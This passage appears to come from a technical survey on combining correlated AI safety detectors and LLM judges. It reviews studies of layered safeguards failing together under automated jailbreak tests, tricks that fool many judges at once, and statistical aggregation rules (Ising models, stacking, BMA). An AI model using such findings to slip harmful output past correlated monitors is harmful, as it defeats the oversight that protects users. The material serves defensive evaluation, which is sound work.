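Difficulty, measured by disagreement among the 100 people, explained only 6.8% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy. Dividing the items into ten levels of difficulty instead of three raised this to 13.5%. But human disagreement may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a model. People can be unanimous about an item that almost every model gets wrong, and this method would count the models' shared failure as unexplained.

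Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. Using 15 models from five families, they measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. In their main comparison, they read each model's judgement with a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing across families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

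By the joint-miss formula, if two detectors each err on 20% of items, lowering phi from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts their joint error rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the less correlated detectors each err on 23% of items, their joint error rate is 9.9%, slightly worse than the original pair's. An operator who replaces a good detector with a weaker one from another vendor could easily let more harmful items past both detectors.

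Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They paired each false claim with an opposite claim, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", where exactly one is true. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. An operator could try something similar with a guard that takes a yes/no question, by asking separately whether an item is harmful and whether it is harmless. This check would catch only contradictions, so it would miss the shared error when two guards consistently call a harmful item harmless.

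### Seven safeguards around one model

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) is the study closest to an operator's problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed protected one language model, Vicuna-7B, with seven safeguards that work in very different ways. These were a guard model, two probes and four others, including a filter based on how predictable the text is and a system prompt that encourages refusal. For each safeguard separately, automated adversarial tests tried to obtain a harmful answer to each of 100 requests, in three independent runs.

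Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, phi ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Most of this correlation could come from the requests and the test itself rather than from weaknesses the safeguards share. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the test repeatedly with no safeguard, the results of pairs of runs had an average phi of 0.620, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that level.

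They then controlled for difficulty, measured by how often the test succeeded on each request without any safeguard. This reduced the average phi of the 15 pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. When they repeated the study with Llama 2, a model that refuses more readily, the same control reduced phi by 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187. The share of correlation that difficulty explains therefore depends on the model and requests tested.

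Pairs that included the guard model had much lower correlations, from 0.014 to 0.110. The guard let through only 3% of attempts, while the predictability filter let through 72%. With those rates, phi could not exceed about 0.11 even if everything that got past the guard also got past the filter, and the observed phi for this pair was 0.11. When one detector rarely fails, phi can therefore be low even if almost everything it misses also gets past the other detector.

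The guard's miss rate also depended on the test, rising from 3% to 19% under a second kind of adversarial test with only about a thirtieth as many attempts. Estimates of its miss rate and phi from the first test would have been badly wrong for the second. Ordinary changes in content could have a similar effect.

These correlations are across requests, not individual prompts, because the tests produced different prompts for different safeguards. The joint-miss formula, however, requires both detectors to judge the same item. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, two safeguards had a phi of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts and both always passed on the model's own answer. Comparing each safeguard with no safeguard is an easy way to detect this problem.

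Combining the separate measurements also underestimated how often harmful answers get through. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, the combined estimate was that 47% of requests would get a harmful answer past all of them, but 57% did when the researchers tested the six together.

When the seven safeguards ran separately on harmless prompts, their refusals overlapped, so at least one safeguard led to a refusal on only 60% of the prompts. The figure would have been 81% if the refusals had been independent. But when all seven ran together, 83% of the prompts got no answer, because some safeguards changed the text that others saw or the way the model responded. Detectors that only read an item and return a score do not interact like this, so the formula should describe them better.

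### Is shared training data the cause?

The closest thing to a natural experiment on guard models is *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026). Feng, Zang and colleagues found that guards trained on WildGuard's or GuardReasoner's data share a weakness that two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data largely lack. Some guards with undisclosed training data have it too. WildGuard supplied 68% of GuardReasoner's data, so the affected guards with known training data mostly draw on one source.

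Comparisons between model families give mixed results. Gorbett and colleagues found that correlations were modestly lower across families than within them, and Kim and colleagues found small effects of sharing a company or an architecture. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish the correlations within families from those between them. The nine judges came from seven families but were still equivalent to about two independent judges.

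A model's family is a poor proxy for its training data. Models in one family may share data, architecture, sources of labels and policies, so a family effect could come from any of these. Models in different families may have learned from much of the same public text. Kim and colleagues found two Helm models from different companies, Google and Writer, that chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. The small family effects therefore show only that being in the same family adds little to whatever most models already have in common, not that shared data matters little.

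Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards are stronger evidence that failures can be correlated without shared training data. Apart from the two probes, the safeguards have no training data in common, and some have none at all, yet they tended to fail on the same requests. The two probes had the highest phi of any pair, 0.646, but that was only 0.026 above the level with no safeguard, a difference well within the noise. All seven safeguards protected the same model, so that model's weaknesses could be the common cause.

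Difficulty is also hard to separate from shared training data. An item may be hard for every detector because none of their training sets contained anything like it. If researchers measure difficulty by how often models fail, controlling for it may remove part of the effect of shared data. This may be one reason why difficulty explained 71% of the correlation in one study and 7% to 14% of the accuracy gap in another, which used a measure of difficulty that came from people. The two studies also differed in task and in the outcome they analyzed.

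Fortuna and Bertalanič audited their answer key for wrong labels and found possible errors in 5.5% of questions. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so wrong labels were not the main source of error. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not determine how much of the rest came from knowledge the models had learned from similar text and how much came from properties of the questions themselves.

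Training the detectors from scratch could separate these causes. A researcher could take two base models, two non-overlapping training sets and two sources of labels, and train a detector with each of the eight combinations. Of the 28 possible pairs, four would share only the base model, four only the training items, four only the source of labels, and four none of these. If training items are the main cause, pairs that share only those should have a clearly higher phi than pairs that share nothing. Repeating each training run would show how high phi gets when only chance differs.

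The guards would need similar error rates, because phi depends on those rates. People who had no part in labelling the training data should label the test items under one written policy, to limit the effect of wrong labels and policy disagreements. For safeguards built around a particular model, Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest the complementary test of changing that model while keeping the safeguards fixed.

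An operator who only wants to know phi for its own detectors still needs many harmful items. When errors are nearly independent, the standard error of phi is about 1/√n, or 0.1 with 100 harmful items, which is as large as the difference between families that Gorbett and colleagues found. At a 1% base rate, a random sample of 1,000 items would contain about 10 harmful items and 990 harmless ones. A detector with a 10% miss rate would miss about one of the harmful items. The harmless items would be enough to estimate the correlation between false alarms fairly well, but detectors that raise false alarms on the same harmless posts do not necessarily miss the same harmful ones. The operator would therefore still have to look for harmful items deliberately.

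## Combination rules that model correlated errors

An operator that has measured the correlations between its detectors' errors can include them in the combination rule. The resulting weights can look strange, and some may be negative.

### Negative weights for informative sources

Take two unbiased estimates of the same number, such as two forecasts of tomorrow's temperature. Their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If the first gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

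w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the first estimate:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

With standard deviations of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the less precise estimate gets a weight of (1 − 1.2)/(4 + 1 − 2.4), or about −0.08, and the more precise estimate gets 1.08.

The noisier estimate is useful here because it helps correct the more precise one. The two tend to err in the same direction, and the noisier one tends to err further. If the noisier estimate is 10 and the more precise one is 7, the 7 is probably a little too high as well, so the best combination is about 6.8, below both. The noisier estimate's weight is negative whenever ρ exceeds σ₂/σ₁, which is 0.5 here.

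| Correlation | Best weight on the noisier estimate | Variance of the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.08 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 0.54 |

The more precise estimate has a variance of 1 on its own. Stacking forbids negative weights, so it would use only that estimate in the last two rows. Compared with allowing negative weights, this raises the variance very little at a correlation of 0.6 and a great deal at 0.9. But if the operator believes the correlation is 0.9 when it is really 0.6, the weight of −0.57 raises the variance to 1.62, much higher than if the operator had ignored the noisier estimate.

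Correlated errors can reverse what a detector's verdict indicates. Suppose detector 1 flags 80% of harmful items and 20% of harmless ones. When detector 1 flags an item, detector 2 also flags it 70% of the time if the item is harmful and 80% if it is harmless. When detector 1 passes an item, detector 2 flags it 20% of the time if the item is harmful and 30% if it is harmless. Overall, detector 2 flags 60% of harmful items and 40% of harmless ones, so it is informative alone. Once the operator knows detector 1's verdict, however, a flag from detector 2 is evidence that the item is harmless.

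In the running example, allowing negative weights produces an absurd result. Weights of 10.5 for A, 10.5 for B and −20 for C still add up to one, and they give every true label a probability of 10.5 × 1.2 − 20 × 0.58, which is exactly 1. C is the best single detector, but it gets a large negative weight because subtracting it magnifies the small gap between the average of A and B, 0.60, and C's 0.58. If C's probability fell to 0.57, the same weights would give a "probability" of 1.2.

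### Pairwise terms in the Ising model

Verdicts need a different formula from numerical estimates. The Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, is one way to write down how several yes/no variables depend on one another. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, apply it to language models that act as judges. Among items with the same true label, the probability of a pattern of verdicts is proportional to

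exp(Σ_j h_j v_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk v_j v_k)

where v_j is 1 if detector j flags the item and 0 if it passes it. The individual term h_j controls how readily detector j flags. The pairwise term W_jk is positive if detectors j and k tend to flag the same items and negative if they tend not to. For example, with two detectors, h = −2.2 for each and W = 3, one detector flags 10% of the items that the other passes and 69% of those that the other flags. If every W is zero, the detectors are conditionally independent.

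The individual terms take different values for harmful and harmless items. If the pairwise terms are the same for both labels, they cancel when Bayes' theorem divides one probability by the other, which leaves

log posterior odds = b + Σ_j c_j v_j

Here c_j is the difference between detector j's two individual terms, and b is a constant that includes the base rate. The best rule is therefore still a weighted vote, but with different weights than under independence.

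Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of harmful items and clear 90% of harmless ones, with an error correlation (phi) of 0.5 for both labels. Then 85.5% of harmful items and 5.5% of harmless ones are flagged by both detectors, so two flags multiply the odds of harm by 15.5. Under independence the factor would be 81. Each verdict therefore moves the log odds by 1.37 instead of 2.20. At a base rate of 1%, the chance of harm after two flags is 14%, compared with 45% under independence.

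If the pairwise terms differ between labels, the best rule needs an extra term for every pair of detectors. For example, if the same two detectors miss independently but their false alarms still have a phi of 0.5, two flags multiply the odds of harm by 14.7 and two passes divide them by 85.5. A disagreement doubles the odds, because disagreements are twice as common among harmful items as among harmless ones. Going from no flags to one therefore raises the odds 171-fold, while going from one to two raises them only 7.4-fold. No weighted vote can reproduce this, because in a weighted vote a detector's flag changes the odds by the same factor whatever the other detector does.

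Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that modeling correlation can matter even with unlimited judges. In one of their cases, every judge votes "yes" on half the items under either label, so no judge is informative alone. But the judges strongly agree only when the true label is "yes". A rule that assumes independence can't use the votes to distinguish the labels, while a rule based on the size of the majority, whether "yes" or "no", becomes almost perfect as judges are added. In a second case, each judge is better than chance, but most judges vote "no" on a fixed share of "yes" items. A weighted vote gets those items wrong however many judges there are.

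### A three-judge reversal

They also give a numerical case with three judges and equally common labels. Judges 1 and 3 tend to flag together, and judge 2 tends not to flag when they do, with the same pairwise terms for both labels. When judge 1 passes an item and judges 2 and 3 flag it, the correct probability of the positive label, here "harmful", is 3.8%. Multiplying the judges' separate likelihood ratios gives 96.8%, even when each judge's error rates are known exactly.

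The reason is that judges 2 and 3 almost never flag the same harmful item. This pattern of verdicts occurs on 0.019% of harmful items and 0.48% of harmless ones. The independent rule cannot represent this correlation, so it overestimates how often the pattern occurs among harmful items by a factor of more than 300.

The case is artificial. Judges 1 and 3 flag 92% and 98% of harmless items but only 28% and 25% of harmful ones, so both are wrong more often than right. The pattern of votes is also rare, occurring in about one item in 400. A rule can be badly wrong about particular items yet lose little accuracy on average. Here, the published probabilities imply that assuming independence lowers accuracy over all eight possible patterns only from 86% to 84%.

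### Six judges on toxic comments

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the model on comments from a public toxicity dataset released by Jigsaw. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. They fitted the model without labels, as in the Dawid-Skene method.

| Rule | Accuracy on toxicity |
|---|---|
| Ising model, separate pairwise terms for each label | 0.79 |
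| Ising model, shared pairwise terms | 0.77 |
| Weighted vote that assumes independence | 0.72 |
| Plain majority vote | 0.69 |

The methods ranked in the same order on two other tasks, judging whether a passage answers a question and judging whether a summary is correct. The better Ising model beat the plain vote by 10 percentage points on the first and 8 on the second.

The toxicity sample was much harder than a typical stream. It drew 1,000 comments from each of four bands, based on the share of annotators who had called the comment toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, and above that. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its annotators had called it toxic, so half the sample is toxic. Annotators were seriously divided on the middle two bands, which also make up half the sample. Some comments had as few as five annotators, so the label could have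 flipped if one of them had changed their mind. Accuracy would probably be higher on ordinary content, where the choice of rule might also matter less.

The researchers tuned any hyperparameters by hand for the best performance. This may have favoured the Ising models, which have more to tune, and an operator without labels could not tune them this way. The results table also omits the best single judge, so it does not show whether combining the six judges was better than using that one alone.

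### Hidden factors that judges share

Pairwise terms describe which detectors agree, but not why. Another approach is to assume that a few hidden factors influence many detectors at once. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that when such a factor is weak, the result is approximately an Ising model whose pairwise terms follow a simple pattern.

Suppose three detectors all react to profanity as well as to harm. Each flags 95% of harmful items with profanity, 60% of harmful items without it, 40% of harmless items with it and 2% of harmless items without it. Half of harmful items and a tenth of harmless ones contain profanity, and the detectors are independent given both the label and the presence of profanity. Three flags then multiply the odds of harm by about 84. A rule that treats the detectors as independent given the label alone would multiply them by about 2,400. If 1% of items are harmful,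 an item with three flags has a 46% probability of being harmful, but that rule would put it at 96%.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate such factors from true quality without labels. Their first version splits the inverse covariance matrix of the judges' scores into a sparse part, which holds direct links between particular judges, and a part that a few hidden factors can explain. It then treats the strongest of these factors as the true quality and weights each judge by how strongly its scores reflect that factor.

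That last step is an assumption. If most detectors respond more strongly to profanity than to harm, the method will measure profanity instead of harm, just as Parisi and colleagues' method can follow a "cartel". Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items as a safeguard.

The second version uses the sparse part to divide the judges into three groups that are independent once the hidden factors are known. It uses the groups' joint behaviour to estimate the judges' average scores in each of four states: good or bad quality, with or without the shared influence. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each state for a new item.

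The tests combined 11 to 20 small language models, and these are the accuracies on three of the datasets:

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE, first version | CARE, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 0.691 | 0.735 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Safer of two responses (PKU-SAFER) | 0.698 | 0.548 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| Preferred of two responses (SHP) | 0.626 | 0.612 | 0.543 | 0.695 |

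On toxicity, both versions beat every method that ignores hidden factors. But the first version did worse than a majority vote on both of the other tasks in the table. On PKU-SAFER, an older label-free method, MACE, scored 0.735, slightly above both versions. The second version beat the majority vote on all six classification and preference datasets, so it looks safer for an operator who has no labels to compare the two versions.

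Another test used tricks that fool many judges at once. When a meaningless opening such as "Thought process:" replaced the answer, a majority vote accepted it as correct 67% of the time, while the second version of CARE never did. For four of the other five tricks, that version still accepted 37% to 50% of the false answers.

### Combining correlated probabilities

The Ising model uses only verdicts. In *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation*, Trick and Rothkopf (2021) use the classifiers' probabilities and labelled data. For each true label, they fit a distribution to each classifier's probabilities. To model correlation between two classifiers, they build each one's probabilities from random quantities, some specific to that classifier and some shared by both. The larger the shared part, the higher the correlation.

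Modeling the correlation shows how much confidence agreement should add. Suppose two classifiers each give a probability of 0.6 to the first of three possible outcomes and 0.2 to each of the others. If the classifiers are independent and their probabilities can be taken at face value, the combined probability of the first outcome is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04), or 0.82. The combined probability falls as the correlation rises, down to 0.6 at a correlation of 1.

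Even at a correlation of 1, the combined probability can differ from the classifiers' original probabilities, because the method also learns whether each classifier is too cautious or too confident. Trick and Rothkopf separate the two effects by applying the same correction to each classifier alone. When they tested football odds from two bookmakers, with correlations of 0.96 or more, combining the odds added nothing beyond this correction.

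On a DNA classification task with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, the combination did better than either corrected classifier. Its average log score was −0.301, compared with −0.421 for an earlier method that also models correlation. On German football odds, it scored −1.108, slightly worse than giving each of the three possible results a probability of one third. Each test set had only 60 items, so these figures are rough.

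The model allows only positive correlations, so it cannot represent A and B in the running example, whose probabilities for harmful items move in exactly opposite directions. An Ising model can represent opposite verdicts, but it would not help either, because A's and B's verdicts carry no information about the label.

### Why better weighting sometimes recovers little

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports much less encouraging results for several weighting methods, which it tested on the nine judges whose errors were strongly correlated. The first three datasets concern language inference, and RewardBench involves choosing the better of two responses. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

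| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights from accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weights from error correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The correlation-based weights come from the inverse of the matrix of phi values, which extends the two-estimate formula to many judges. They helped on three datasets and hurt on AlphaNLI. The other two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges, even though the accuracy weights used the correct labels.

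This is consistent with the toxicity result. The prediction for independent judges assumes information that correlated verdicts may not contain, so a rule can be nearly optimal and still close little of the gap. The toxicity experiment measured improvement over a plain vote rather than how much of that gap was closed. None of the methods in the table can use pairwise terms, which accounted for the last two points of accuracy on toxicity.

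How much the judges differ probably matters too. When all judges are equally accurate and equally correlated, the inverse matrix gives them equal weights, which is the same as a plain vote. On MNLI the nine judges' error rates ranged only from 28% to 36%, which left little room for better weights to help. The toxicity judges may have differed more, for instance in how readily they call a comment toxic, but the published accuracies are not enough to tell.

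*Nine Judges* overgeneralizes when it argues that no weighting scheme, including methods like CARE that it did not test, can extract a third independent vote from about 2.2 effective ones. The effective number describes an equally weighted average. In the two-estimate example, the best combination has a lower variance at a correlation of 0.9 than at zero. Correlation can help when the sources are unequal, but only if the operator can estimate it well, and the loss on AlphaNLI suggests that this estimate can easily go wrong.

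Accuracy is also a poor measure of what these models do best, which is estimate probabilities. With two equally good detectors and a phi of 0.5, modelling the correlation cut the probability of harm after two flags from 45% to 14%. Both values are below a 50% threshold, so the verdict and the accuracy would not change. But an operator who sends items above 30% to human reviewers would send this item at 45% and not at 14%.

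### Parameters and labels

The table counts the numbers that each rule has to estimate for yes/no labels, leaving out the base rate.

| Rule | Six detectors | Ten detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic stacking | 7 | 11 |
| Separate error rates, assuming independence | 12 | 20 |
| Ising model, shared pairwise terms | 27 | 65 |
| Ising model, separate pairwise terms | 42 | 110 |
| Trick and Rothkopf's correlated fusion | 88 | 224 |
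| A separate probability for every pattern of verdicts | 126 | 2,046 |

Without labels, the larger models cannot be estimated from a small panel of detectors. Three detectors' verdicts provide seven independent frequencies, but the Ising model with shared pairwise terms has ten unknowns, including the base rate. By this count, it needs at least four detectors, and the version with separate pairwise terms needs at least five. Computation also grows quickly with the number of detectors, because exact probabilities require a sum over every pattern of verdicts, about a billion for 30 detectors. Balasubramanian and colleagues avoid the sum by predicting each judge's verdict from the others' in a series of logistic regressions.

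Label-free estimates are even harder to make when harm is rare. Zhao and colleagues show how many items are enough for the second version of CARE, and that number grows with the inverse square of the share of items in the rarest state. If that share falls from 25% to 0.5% and nothing else changes, the number rises 2,500-fold.

The Ising model is most useful when labels are missing, because labels allow a much simpler method. If the pairwise terms are the same for both labels, the best rule is a logistic regression on the verdicts. With six detectors, an operator can fit its seven coefficients directly, without estimating the pairwise terms. If the pairwise terms differ by label, the operator can add the product of each pair of verdicts as an input, which brings the total to 22 coefficients.

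Even 22 coefficients are hard to estimate when few items are harmful. If two independent detectors each miss 10% of harmful items, we expect both to miss the same item only once in 100 labelled harmful items. Using the same pairwise terms for harmful and harmless items lets the harmless items help estimate them, but this assumes that misses are correlated across detectors in the same way as false alarms.

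### Keeping or discounting weak judges

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues against simplifying the problem by dropping the weakest detectors. For an ideal predictor, an extra detector cannot worsen the expected log score, because the predictor can ignore it. A detector that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, since a weight of −0.85 instead of 0.85 reverses its votes.

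Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with the most accurate 3, 5 or 10, on four benchmarks that ask which of two responses is better. The combination rule assumed that the judges were independent. On JudgeBench, the full panel of 38 was right 73.9% of the time and had a log score of −1.224, worse than giving every answer a probability of one half. The three most accurate judges were right 80.3% of the time and had a log score of −0.501. This result would be expected from a rule that counts related judges as separate evidence.

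Li then recalibrated the combined probabilities on labelled items, and the order reversed. The full panel scored −0.016 on JudgeBench and the top five scored −0.019. On RewardBench 2, the scores were −0.006 and −0.013. The full panel did better in every comparison except the one against the top ten on LLMBar.

The recalibrated scores are suspiciously good. A log score of −0.016 means a typical probability of about 98% on the correct answer, from votes that had been right 74% of the time. Li also reports that recalibration barely changes the ranking of the items. Possibly nearly all the items had the same label, such as "the first response is better", so that recalibration could succeed while making almost no use of the judges' votes. If so, the comparison is poor evidence about the value of weak judges. The theoretical argument still holds, but only for a predictor that already has accurate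 information about how the judges behave. Li advises removing judges that are reliably below chance, although in theory their votes are worth reversing.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) keeps all the judges but learns without labels how much to discount each one. It assumes that every item has a hidden quality and each judge has a reliability, which measures how sharply its ratings respond to that quality. A judge's influence is roughly proportional to the square of its reliability, so a judge that rates at random has almost none. Reliability must be positive, so the method can give almost no weight to a judge that is usually wrong, but it cannot reverse that judge's ratings.

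On three benchmarks, AGORA's scores correlated more strongly with human ratings than those of the other score-combining methods tested. Part of its advantage is that it estimates only five parameters per judge on a five-point scale, while Dawid-Skene estimates 20. Both estimate two for yes/no verdicts, so the smaller number of parameters would help only an operator whose detectors grade severity.

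Ahn also shows when the extra estimation improves accuracy. A plain average loses a fixed amount of accuracy by ignoring differences between judges, while AGORA's loss is inversely proportional to the number of items. The more the judges differ, the fewer items AGORA needs to become more accurate than the average. The proof assumes that judges are independent once the hidden quality is known, so shared blind spots could cause errors in AGORA much as they do in Dawid-Skene.

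## What the weights say about each detector

In the running example, C is the most informative detector alone but gets no weight, so a combination weight is not a reliable measure of a detector's individual merit. Researchers often read it as one. *MAISTEP* (2025), which stacks four algorithms to estimate the radius, mass and age of stars, describes the weights as "directly reflecting each algorithm's relative importance". *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), which looks for image models adapted to produce child sexual abuse material, fits non-negative weights to a set of classifiers and states that the individually more informative ones dominate.

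### Accuracy, contribution and single items

If trust means accuracy alone, a BMA weight can identify the best detector, at least by log score, because BMA with equal priors ranks trained detectors in the order of their log scores. The size of the weight is much less informative because it also depends on the amount of labelled data. C's BMA weight rises from 0.6 with 10 labelled items to 0.992 with 50, although C's lead over A and B is the same throughout. Stacking weights do not preserve the order of the log scores.

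A confusion matrix estimated from labels measures accuracy directly for verdicts at one threshold, and it keeps misses and false alarms apart. That matters because the best detector can change with the base rate. Hu compares moderators by their expected cost,

(1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the base rate and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. If the two errors cost the same and half of all items are harmful, Qwen2.5 32B costs 0.137 per item and OLMo 2 7B costs 0.320. At a base rate of 1%, the costs are 0.185 and 0.102. OLMo is then the cheaper choice even though it misses 54% of harmful items, because it raises fewer false alarms. A single weight cannot express both rankings.

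If trust in a detector means how much it contributes to the combination, BMA weights and confusion matrices are little help because they describe each detector separately. Stacking weights account for overlap between detectors. A zero weight means that the detector would not improve the best linear pool of the others on the labelled set. However, the size of a positive weight is a poor guide to contribution. Among the stock-return models, the one with the smallest positive weight was the hardest to replace. Bosch and colleagues found that one of their nonlinear combination methods did poorly on average, but a further layer of stacking often selected it because it excelled on particular datasets.

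BMA and ordinary stacking give each detector one weight for all items, so the weight doesn't show how reliable the detector is on a particular item. A confusion matrix shows how far a detector's flag or pass should move the odds, but only on average. Detector A's overall matrix looks like that of a coin toss. Separate matrices for explicit and coded items would show that A is always right on explicit items and always wrong on coded ones, which an operator needs to know when A flags a post.

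### A weight as a share of wins

Yao and colleagues prove that each detector's stacking weight is approximately the share of items it *wins*, provided the detectors are *locally separable*. A detector wins an item if it gives the true label a higher probability than any other detector does. The detectors are locally separable, with constants L and ε, if the winner's log probability exceeds every other detector's by at least L on all but a share ε of items. The approximation applies when L is large and ε is small. More exactly, using the shares of wins as weights would lose at most an amount of order ε + exp(−L) in log score compared with the best weights.

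The proof shows why the size of a detector's winning margin has little effect on the weights when it wins easily. If detector k wins an item easily, the pool's probability on the true label is almost entirely w_k p_k, so its logarithm is approximately log w_k + log p_k. The weights do not affect log p_k, so stacking comes close to maximising the sum, over all detectors, of each detector's share of wins times log w_k. That sum is largest when the weights equal the shares.

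Yao, Pirš and colleagues work through a two-model example in *Appendices to "Bayesian hierarchical stacking"*. The outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 1. Model 1 spreads a probability of 1 − δ evenly over the range from −4 to 0 and δ evenly over the range from 0 to 2. Model 2 swaps the two probabilities. For any δ below one half, model 1 gives the outcome a higher probability density three quarters of the time. The same arithmetic applies to two detectors if three quarters of the items are explicit and the rest are coded, one detector gives the true label a probability of 1 − δ on explicit items and δ on coded ones, and the other swaps those probabilities.

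The stacking weight of model 1 is (0.75 − δ)/(1 − 2δ), up to a maximum of 1. The BMA columns use the expected log scores for 1 and 10 outcomes:

| δ | Stacking weight of model 1 | BMA weight, 1 outcome | BMA weight, 10 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.755 | 0.909 | above 0.999 |
| 0.10 | 0.813 | 0.750 | above 0.999 |
| 0.20 | 0.917 | 0.667 | 0.999 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.634 | 0.996 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.732 |

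As δ rises, the two models become more alike. BMA weights move towards an even split because each outcome provides less evidence for one model over the other. Stacking weights become more polarised because model 2's advantage on its quarter of the outcomes no longer makes up for its disadvantage on the rest. (The supplement gives one third as the point where model 2 drops out, but the densities it defines give one quarter.) Under BMA, a weight near 1 can therefore mean that the rival is far worse, while under stacking it can mean that the rival is too similar to be useful.

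Widening an already wide margin hardly affects stacking. In the detector version with δ = 0.01, if the weaker detector's probability on explicit items falls from 0.01 to 0.001, its stacking weight drops only from 0.245 to 0.243. Under BMA, the same change multiplies the odds against the weaker detector by another factor of ten for every explicit item. Yao and colleagues loosely describe BMA as computing the probability that a model is true, if one of them has to be, and stacking as computing the probability that a model is the best.

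The running example is not well separated, since A and B differ only by a factor of three on any item. If only those two are available and 65% of items are explicit, A wins 65% of items but gets a weight of 0.8. If 75% are explicit, B wins 25% of items but gets a weight of 0. A second theorem limits how often a detector with zero weight can win, but the limit is about exp(−L) + ε, which is one third here. Guard models are probably even less separated, because on easy items several of them will give the true label a probability close to 1. An operator who wants each detector's share of wins can count them on the labelled set.

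### Vehtari's advice

Aki Vehtari, a co-author of both stacking papers, explains in the Stan forum thread *LOO Visualization / Stacking* that non-zero pseudo-BMA+ weights indicate models with similar predictive performance. Non-zero stacking weights also indicate that the models' predictions differ in a way that makes the combination better than any single model. In *Model stacking and LOO (brms models)*, Vehtari notes that if several models make identical predictions, pseudo-BMA gives them equal weights and the analyst can choose any one of them.

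That thread also describes a case where stacking gave surprising weight to two simple regressions as well as to a larger one that contained both. Vehtari inferred that the larger model's prior could be improved, since a better-specified version should have made the simpler models unnecessary.

In *LOO-IC and ELPD_loo weights*, a user asked why the fourth-best of eight models had a stacking weight of 0.227 when the third-best had 0.038. Vehtari replied that five of the models performed about equally well. One of those five had a weight of zero, probably because it closely resembled another. A similar thread, *Loo_compare vs averaging/weighting via stacking or pseudo-BMA weighting*, recommends checking how the predictions of the weighted models differ. An operator can do this by reading the items on which the detectors disagree.

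*Cross-validation FAQ* (Vehtari, 2020) recommends comparing models by the difference in their summed log scores. It treats a difference below 4 as small and recommends comparing a larger one with its standard error. With 200 evenly split items, C leads A by 22 with a standard error of about 8, so C's lead is fairly secure. But a pool that gives C a weight of 0.3 scores only 2 below the pool that gives it zero, which is a small difference. The FAQ also recommends adding a measure suited to the application, since the better of two models may still be useless in practice.

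### Recalibrating C

The relabelling that makes C almost perfect is an *order-preserving* map, which changes the probabilities but never ranks a lower-scored item above a higher-scored one. If the map sends 0.58 to 0.99 and 0.42 to 0.01, C's log score rises from −0.545 to −0.010 and its stacking weight goes from 0 to 1, although none of its verdicts change. C's original weight was zero because its probabilities were too close to 0.5, not because it classified items poorly.

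Detector A gives harmful coded items 0.3 and harmless ones 0.7, so correcting it fully would mean reversing their order. An order-preserving map can at most give both groups 0.5 while moving the explicit items close to certainty.

C's weight can also go from 0 to 1 without any change to C. Suppose the operator applies temperature scaling to A and B only. A's log score is best at a temperature of about 1.87, which lowers A's probability on the true label from 0.9 to 0.76 for explicit items and raises it from 0.3 to 0.39 for coded ones. This improves A's log score from −0.655 to −0.607. But although scaling improves A and B separately, it makes their equal pool worse, lowering its probability on the true label from 0.6 to 0.576. C's probability is 0.58, so stacking now puts all the weight on C.

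In real guard models, too, the probabilities are less reliable than the rankings, usually because they are too extreme. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard ranked items well but made comparatively many wrong predictions with over 90% confidence. A low weight for such a model might reflect only those extreme probabilities.

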